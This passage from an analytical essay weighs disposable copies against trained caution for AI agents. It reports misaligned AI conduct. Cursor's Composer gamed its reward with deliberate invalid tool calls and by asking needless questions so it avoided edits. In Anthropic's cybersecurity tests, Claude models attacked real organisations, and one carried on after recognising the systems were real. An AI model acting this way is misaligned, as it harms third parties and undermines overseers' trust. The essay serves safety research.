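Adding mock apps improved results on all tasks except those that span multiple apps. If both versions used the same batch size, the one with mock apps also made half as many attempts on real phones, which would limit exposure to live systems.

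Tang and colleagues conclude more than their comparison supports. They write that mock-app training alone is not enough, but they didn't train a version with reinforcement in mock apps only, so the real phones' contribution to the best result is unknown. The mock apps both reset and give a more reliable reward, and either difference could explain the gain. The numbers are also small. Successes on cross-app tasks fell from 11 to 10 to 9, which means very little. Establishing the overall rise from 36.7 to 45.3 per cent would take roughly 250 separate tasks per model, though fewer might be enough because all the models attempted the same ones.

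Lasting state matters most in cross-app tasks, because the agent has to carry something from one program to the next. In one example, the agent had to write a leave request in one app and save it as a document in another. The model that was trained only on recordings pasted whatever was already on the clipboard, while the version with both kinds of training copied the new text first. Tang and colleagues suggest that cross-app scores stayed low because most mock tasks involve a single app. The cross-app tasks are hard, but Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48 per cent of them.

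The researchers counted completed tasks, so their results don't show that real apps taught the model caution. They describe the irreversible effects of exploring in real apps as a drawback that requires extra risk controls, not as a source of useful lessons.

### Composer learns from its users

Of the companies that have publicly described training on live use, Cursor has gone furthest. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company updates its Composer model from the reactions of people using it for their own work. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

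Cursor serves the current version of the model to users and records what they do with its output. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if tests show it isn't worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from the same version of the model that Cursor is updating, or nearly the same one. The company says older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

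Training on live use rules out the usual group of attempts at the same task. Cursor can't run one request 64 times in a customer's repository and keep the best result, and no two customers start from the same state. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and needs large batches to show progress. Tests that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users found modest gains. The agent's edits survived in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

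Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Cursor now counts such calls as failures.

The second case looks more like caution. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. The model then does best to ask whenever its chance of a good edit is below 50 per cent, however clear the request is. If a question earned −0.4 instead, the model would do best to attempt any edit with a better than 30 per cent chance of being good. Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed under their original reward,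 so the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if they hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Live training taught an agent to avoid risk to its own score. The agent earned the same reward for clarifying an ambiguous request as for asking a question to avoid a difficult one. Its caution also had nothing to do with other people's files. Cursor's published measures cover whether the agent's edits survive and whether the user is satisfied, so both improve if the agent overwrites a colleague's work and the user keeps the result. The feedback Cursor describes typically arrives within an hour, but the colleague may not discover the loss until the next morning.

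Training on real, persistent state therefore doesn't guarantee that the owners of that state have any influence on the reward. The developer still has to find out whether someone else lost something and trace that loss to the rollout that caused it.

### Simulating the tools

Cursor says it uses live data because simulations are never quite accurate. Federico Cassano of Cursor adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in production.

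A good enough simulation of the live system would avoid both the exposure and the difference in behaviour. In the most ambitious published attempt, OpenAI used a language model to simulate tool responses and predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave inside the company. If the agent "deletes" a virtual machine, the simulator writes a believable reply while the real machine keeps running.

When Sol judged pairs of sessions, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42 per cent of the time. If we assume that it truly recognised the real session in a share $d$ of pairs and guessed in the others, then

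$$\frac{1-d}{2} = 0.42$$

and $d$ is 16 per cent. By that reckoning, the simulation gave itself away in about one pair in six. But the figure also depends on how good the judge is, and a weak judge would make any simulator look realistic.

OpenAI used this system to forecast misbehaviour, not to train the model. Training would require a much more accurate simulator, because reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards actions the simulator gets wrong, while a forecast needs only plausible replies to what the agent happens to do. If the simulator wrongly made a dropped table easy to restore, the agent would learn to drop tables.

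Small errors in a simulated environment also accumulate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that predict the results of actions, cites one study in which such models got about 99 per cent of single steps right in simple text environments. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 50-step rollout has only about a 60 per cent chance of containing none. If a deleted record reappears halfway through, the simulated database can't teach an agent that deletions last. Ordinary software keeps state more reliably, so a developer who wants lasting state would probably use real files and databases inside a private environment, and simulate only the services that can't be copied.

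### The case against exploring on live systems

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of simulated feedback for agents, lists practical objections to learning directly from real environments. Trial and error is slow and expensive, mistakes may be impossible to undo, the agent can learn what an action does only by taking it, and nobody can run thousands of copies of an online service side by side. The survey doesn't conclude that simulation can replace reality, and it warns that a confidently wrong simulator may be worse than none.

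Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, writes that an agent that can take real actions must train on a sandboxed copy, a mock service or a dry run, "never against the live system". Exploration involves actions nobody anticipated, and a training program will try them thousands of times with no one watching. In Verma's approach, the model first learns from recorded sessions and from pairs of better and worse actions, then by reinforcement learning in a sandbox, and then does a dry run. Only the finished agent works on the live system, with limits on what it may touch and how often, and with human approval for risky steps.

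This argument rests on experience rather than an experiment, but simple arithmetic supports it. Training with batches of 1,024 rollouts, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2, for 50 updates, as in PhoneBuddy, would take 51,200 rollouts. If the agent destroys something valuable once in 10,000 rollouts, training on live systems would cause about five such losses. The agent would learn little from them, because only about one batch in ten would contain any, and learning faster from experience would require more losses. In a private simulation, a developer can set up dangerous situations on purpose and let the agent fail as many times as it needs to learn.

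Cursor technically breaks Verma's rule, since its model, Composer, learns from work in real repositories. But the rule is aimed at an untrained agent trying things out, and Composer reaches users only after extensive simulated training and a round of tests. Users get roughly what the product would have given them anyway, and much of that is code they can read and reject. This defense is weaker for commands, because nobody can reject a deletion that has already run. A company that trains this way could reasonably learn from live edits while requiring approval for destructive commands. It could also require each new version to pass a test for overwriting other people's work before release. Otherwise, with new versions as often as every five hours, a less cautious one could reach users before anyone had reported the first loss.

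Consent is harder to settle than the engineering. A user can agree to let a company train on recorded sessions, and OpenAI says it analyses ChatGPT conversations for its forecasts only if users have let it use their data to improve models. Agreeing to share a record is different from agreeing to bear the risk of an experimental version, and a user who declines to share may still receive the new model five hours later.

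The people an agent could harm on a shared server often haven't consented to its use. The user who starts the agent has accepted the product's terms, and their employer may have signed a contract, but a colleague with uncommitted edits and the customers whose records are in the team's database haven't agreed to anything. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training on accounts and devices they own, but an agent that practises booking hotels on such an account still takes rooms from real guests.

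The standard for such cases in research on human subjects is that the people who bear the risk should know about it and be able to refuse. A developer could meet this standard on a server where everyone has agreed to take part, the backups are out of the agent's reach and the company pays for lost work. Few shared systems are like that, and it's hard to see how one with outside customers could be.

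## Using copies and trained caution together

Most teams cannot let an agent learn by making mistakes on their live systems. They can give it a disposable copy of those systems, choose a model whose developer trained it to be careful, or do both. How much each adds to the other depends on where the harm would happen.

### Ten harmful tasks in ten thousand

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose a team gives an agent 10,000 tasks and, without protection, 10 of them would cause harm. Nine would cause harm inside the workspace, such as an overwritten file or a dropped table. The other would cause harm outside it, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

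Let $c$ be the share of workspace harm that a disposable copy contains, and let $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ be the shares of workspace and outside harm that training prevents. The expected number of harmful tasks is

$$H = 9(1-c)(1-t_{\text{in}}) + (1-t_{\text{out}})$$

If the copy contains all workspace harm, $c$ is 1 and the first term disappears.

| Training | Harmful tasks without a copy | Harmful tasks with a copy |
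|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Halves workspace harm only | 5.5 | 1 |
| Halves both kinds | 5 | 0.5 |

Halving workspace harm prevents 4.5 harmful tasks if the agent works on the original files, but none if it works in a copy. Halving harm outside the workspace prevents 0.5 in both cases. When an agent already works in a copy, training therefore helps most by reducing harm outside the workspace, so a team that uses copies should care mainly about how its agent handles messages, payments and credentials.

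OpenAI's training against overwriting colleagues' edits mostly belongs in the middle row. It still has some value alongside copies because real copies have gaps. If one of the nine workspace accidents gets past the copy, perhaps because a settings file still points to the team's database, the copy alone leaves 2 harmful tasks. Adding training that halves workspace harm reduces this to 1.5.

Counting tasks also leaves out how bad each accident is. If a workspace accident loses the team 8 hours of work and an outside one loses 80, the team loses 152 hours with the unprotected agent. The copy alone reduces this to 80 hours, and training that halves both kinds of accident does slightly better, at 76. Using both reduces the loss to 40 hours.

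Whether a developer gets the middle row or the bottom one depends on how far the caution generalizes. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training on ethical dilemmas similar to one of its tests improved the model's results on that test but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour in situations very unlike the training material. The experiments concerned misaligned behaviour in general, not lost files, but they suggest that training an agent on thousands of rollouts with conflicting edits may do little to make it careful with payments.

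### Which remedy suits which state

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. These conditions explain much of the division below.

| State | Main remedy | Reason |
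|---|---|---|
| Source files | Worktree or copy-on-write folder | Copies are quick to make, and Git can merge the result |
| Test databases | Database branch, or rebuilding from a script | Nobody needs the contents afterwards |
| Production databases | Rehearsal on a branch, then restricted access, approval and trained caution | The final change has to reach the real data, which other people keep changing |
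| Cloud resources | Separate account, narrow credentials, spending limits and delayed deletion | The provider holds the state, and copies cost money to run |
| Messages | Approval queue and trained caution | Nobody can make a recipient forget a message |
| Payments | Spending limits, approval and trained caution | A refund may not reverse everything the payment set off |

Even source files are easier to copy in advance than to repair afterwards, because an agent that edits only a copy leaves nothing to undo in the original. In 48 small tests of ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file, Waghmare and Sufi confirmed that restoring the saved version erases anyone else's later edit, while a merge kept it if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. They also found that the usual way to undo a Git commit, a soft reset, didn't fully restore the repository if a merge had been in progress.

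For a test database, an imperfect undo is usually good enough. In SQLite, a small database system, deleting a table the agent had just created could leave behind an empty internal table, which a team can ignore if it is about to delete the whole database. The only caution the agent needs here is to check that it is connected to the test database.

Production data needs more protection than a branch provides. A branch lets the agent test a change safely, but the team still has to make that change on the real database, which may contain rows that the branch didn't. In another of the SQLite tests, deleting the agent's new table also destroyed a row that someone else had added to it. Careful behaviour and a restricted account protect such rows.

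Cloud resources fall in between. A team can give the agent a separate account and delete everything in it later, but many resources exist only at the provider. As Guo and colleagues point out, an agent can see and change the state of these resources only through the operations the provider offers.

For messages and payments, *POLAR* (2026) gives a numerical version of the same distinction. POLAR is a system that checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. It scores reversibility from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse gets a weight $w_a$, and one that can only be compensated gets

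$$\phi = w_a(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$$

where $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the part that compensation doesn't recover. If $w_a$ is 1 and cancelling a booking forfeits a fifth of its value, the score is 0.8. Any action classed as an external side effect gets 0, whatever the agent could do about it later.

These hard cases are common among the tools that agents can use. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers on a scale from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which covers sending content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 (57 per cent) in R4. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the draft labels with an AI's help and approved 148 ratings. Half of these matched the draft and most of the others were higher, so the true share in R4 may be larger. However, a list of tools doesn't show how often agents use each one.

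### Caution that depends on the label

An agent that works sometimes in a copy and sometimes on a live server needs to behave differently in each. With conditional caution, the agent acts boldly when its state is disposable and carefully when it isn't. Either someone tells the agent which kind of state it has, or the agent or its harness checks.

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the model's instructions. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a system prompt that tells the model its environment is safe and isolated, so it can explore freely. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample prompt for live work that encourages Claude to take local, reversible actions such as editing files, but tells it to ask before doing anything hard to reverse or visible to others. The prompt mentions `git reset --hard` and warns against discarding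 unfamiliar files that may be someone's unfinished work.

Anthropic's sample sorts actions by type and doesn't mention whether the agent has a copy. An agent that follows it would ask permission for a harmless reset in a worktree. On the shared server, the agent might edit a file containing the colleague's uncommitted changes without asking, since editing counts as reversible. A team could improve the sample by stating which folders are copies and which hold other people's work.

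A developer could also train conditional caution with a small change to the damage penalty:

$$R_i = T_i - \lambda \ell D_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the task reward, $D_i$ marks damage in rollout $i$, and $\ell$ is 1 if the environment is labeled "live" and 0 if it is labeled "disposable". The update would reinforce completing the task destructively in a copy and discourage doing so on a live system, so the agent would learn to reset copies freely but check before resetting live systems. All rollouts in a group would need the same label, or the algorithm would compare rewards calculated under different rules. The closest published training method is OpenAI's, which teaches models to follow a confirmation policy that developers can adjust.

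Software can check whether the earlier state has been saved, so nobody has to rely on the model's judgement. Waghmare and Sufi's program normally asks for approval before a risky call, but it can skip this step if the harness confirms the save. If the save fails, the program asks for approval as usual. Saving a file does not give the agent permission to send it to anyone.

They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see what difference this would make. In the 1,209 runs without planted malicious instructions, their program would have asked 1,904 questions, and the waiver removed one. It removed another 14 from the runs with malicious instructions. All 15 questions were about additions to files, and the simulated restores worked every time. The waiver made almost no difference for ordinary users, probably because the tasks included few changes that restoring a saved file could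 undo. Coding agents edit files constantly and should benefit more, but nobody has measured that.

Permission systems can check ownership as well. On its engineering blog, Anthropic describes a classifier that blocks some risky actions in Claude Code, its coding agent. When a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier blocks this kind of deletion because the job could belong to someone else. Most actions never reach the classifier because ordinary permission rules allow them first.

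### When the label is wrong

Calling a disposable copy "live" wastes some time, while calling a live system "disposable" can destroy it. Suppose bold behaviour saves $b$ minutes per task, the disposable label is wrong with probability $q$, and a bold agent on a live system causes a loss of $L$ minutes with probability $d$. Trusting the label pays only if

$$q < \frac{b}{dL}$$

In an invented example, trusting the label saves 2 minutes per task, and a wrong label has a one-in-ten chance of causing damage that loses 8 hours of work. The label can then be wrong in up to 4 per cent of tasks before the expected loss exceeds the time saved. If the live system is a customer database that would take 500 hours to rebuild, the label can be wrong in only about one task in 1,500.

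In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had wrongly told its Claude models that everything in some cybersecurity tests was a simulation without internet access. In the tests, Claude had to break into fictional companies' computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

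Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Irregular was still running its own investigation when the report appeared, so the details come mostly from Anthropic.

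The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, it reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself back into the simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
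- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the computer was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that only the newest model stopped, but cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence. They were also instructed to attack, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a mislabelled coding agent would delete something. The incidents do show that a model can keep accepting a false label despite strong evidence against it.

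Wang and colleagues found something similar in more ordinary failures when they had Claude analyse 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the crucial error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. An agent trained with labels that are always right would have even less reason to question one. A developer could therefore falsely label some training environments as disposable, leave clues that they are not, such as a colleague's recent edits, and penalize damage there despite the label.

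A harness can also test the disposable label before the agent starts. It could try to reach the internet and the live database with the agent's own credentials, and apply the label only if both attempts fail. Anthropic says properly checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem.

In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to act the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and considers it prudent to behave as though the consequences may be real. An agent can follow this guidance and still be less cautious when it knows it is working on a copy. It can reset a worktree freely because the harness has confirmed that the original is elsewhere, while treating an unfamiliar company's server as possibly real even if the situation feels like a test.

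### How the remedies interfere

The formula for $H$ assumes that a copy does not affect the agent's habits or what developers know about them. Neither assumption is safe, although the evidence is thin.

Copies can hide careless behaviour. In the invented example, if a new model version doubled the number of harmful actions, reported accidents would rise from 10 to 20 in 10,000 tasks without copies, but only from 1 to 2 with them. By the usual 5 per cent test, detecting the increase would take about 11,500 tasks per version without copies and 115,000 with them. A worktree hides even more because it doesn't contain the colleague's uncommitted edits, so there is no damage to reveal the agent's carelessness. A copy-on-write folder does contain them. Before deleting the copy, a harness could check whether the edits survived and, with users' permission, send the result to the developer.

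Narrow training can conceal problems too. Anthropic warns that its training on test-like dilemmas made misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

Work done in copies could also teach the next model to be careless. Developers already reuse recorded sessions. Verma's book, for instance, has a chapter on converting Claude's recorded runs into training data. Suppose a developer keeps only successful runs, and 10 per cent of all runs were destructive. If destructive runs succeed 80 per cent of the time and careful ones 50 per cent, the share of destructive runs in the training data is

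$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 15\%$$

If the next model imitates those proportions and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 22 per cent and then 31. None of these runs would cause a complaint in a copy, so nobody would have an obvious reason to remove them. This effect remains a conjecture, because nobody appears to have measured it and the success rates are invented. A developer could guard against it by recording whether each session took place in a copy and applying the damage check before keeping the session.

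There is some direct evidence that trained caution can also waste effort in a copy. *ClawsBench* (2026) examined 7,224 agent runs in simulated offices and lists excessive refusal among eight recurring problems. According to Anthropic's prompting guide, Claude Opus 5 already checks its own work well, and leftover instructions to verify it add time and text. In a worktree, an agent that asks before every reset interrupts someone to protect disposable files.

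The interruptions can then weaken protection elsewhere. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak of Cursor write that people stop reading approval requests carefully after seeing too many. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for how models should behave, also warns that confirming trivial actions can train users to approve everything. Neither measures this effect. Waghmare and Sufi's replay, which had about 1.6 questions per ordinary run, gives an idea of the scale. At that rate, an agent that would do harm in 10 of 10,000 tasks would ask about 1,600 questions for each harmful task. A person who has clicked "yes" all morning for actions in a worktree may well do the same in the afternoon, when the question concerns a production database.

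### Who bears the cost

A model developer pays for training once, and every customer gets the result. But each organisation that deploys the agent has to arrange its own copies, learn which of its systems are live, and keep those arrangements working as its systems change. Waghmare and Sufi's program, for example, can classify a call and confirm that someone has saved the earlier state, but the deploying organisation has to provide the backups, the recovery commands and the protection for later edits.

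Suppose training that halves both kinds of harm costs a developer $1 million and reaches 5,000 organisations, each of which runs 10,000 tasks a year. That is $200 per organisation. Suppose also that setting up copies costs each organisation $3,000 in staff time. With these invented prices and the harm rates from the first calculation, the first-year costs are:

| Remedy | Harm prevented per organisation | Cost per harmful task prevented |
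|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 5 | $40 |
| Copies alone | 9 | $333 |
| Training added to copies | 0.5 | $400 |
| Copies added to training | 4.5 | $667 |

Training is the cheaper remedy if there are no copies, because many organisations share the cost. Once every organisation has copies, the same training prevents a tenth as much harm. It may still be worth $400 to prevent a wrong payment, but a developer that compared only the number of accidents could decide to spend the money on something else.

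The developer also doesn't own the files at risk. It benefits from a careful model mainly through its reputation and sales, and customers who use copies have fewer chances to notice whether a model is careful. Good copies may therefore give developers less commercial reason to train for caution, though this too is conjecture. A developer that sells a cloud agent with its own containers pays for both the copies and the training, so it has a stronger reason to balance them.

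OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives an example of a loss that several parties could have prevented. A user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Having the agent work on a copy of the user's files would not have prevented the purchase. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable. The user or their employer could not easily have retrained it, but they could have set a spending limit or required approval for purchases.

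If both remedies fail, the colleague with uncommitted edits loses them. Usually only the deploying organisation knows that the colleague exists, so it has to protect those edits whatever the developer does. To decide what other protection it needs, it would have to know how the model behaves outside the workspace. Developers could help by reporting harm inside and outside the workspace separately, since an organisation with good copies mainly needs the figure for harm outside it.
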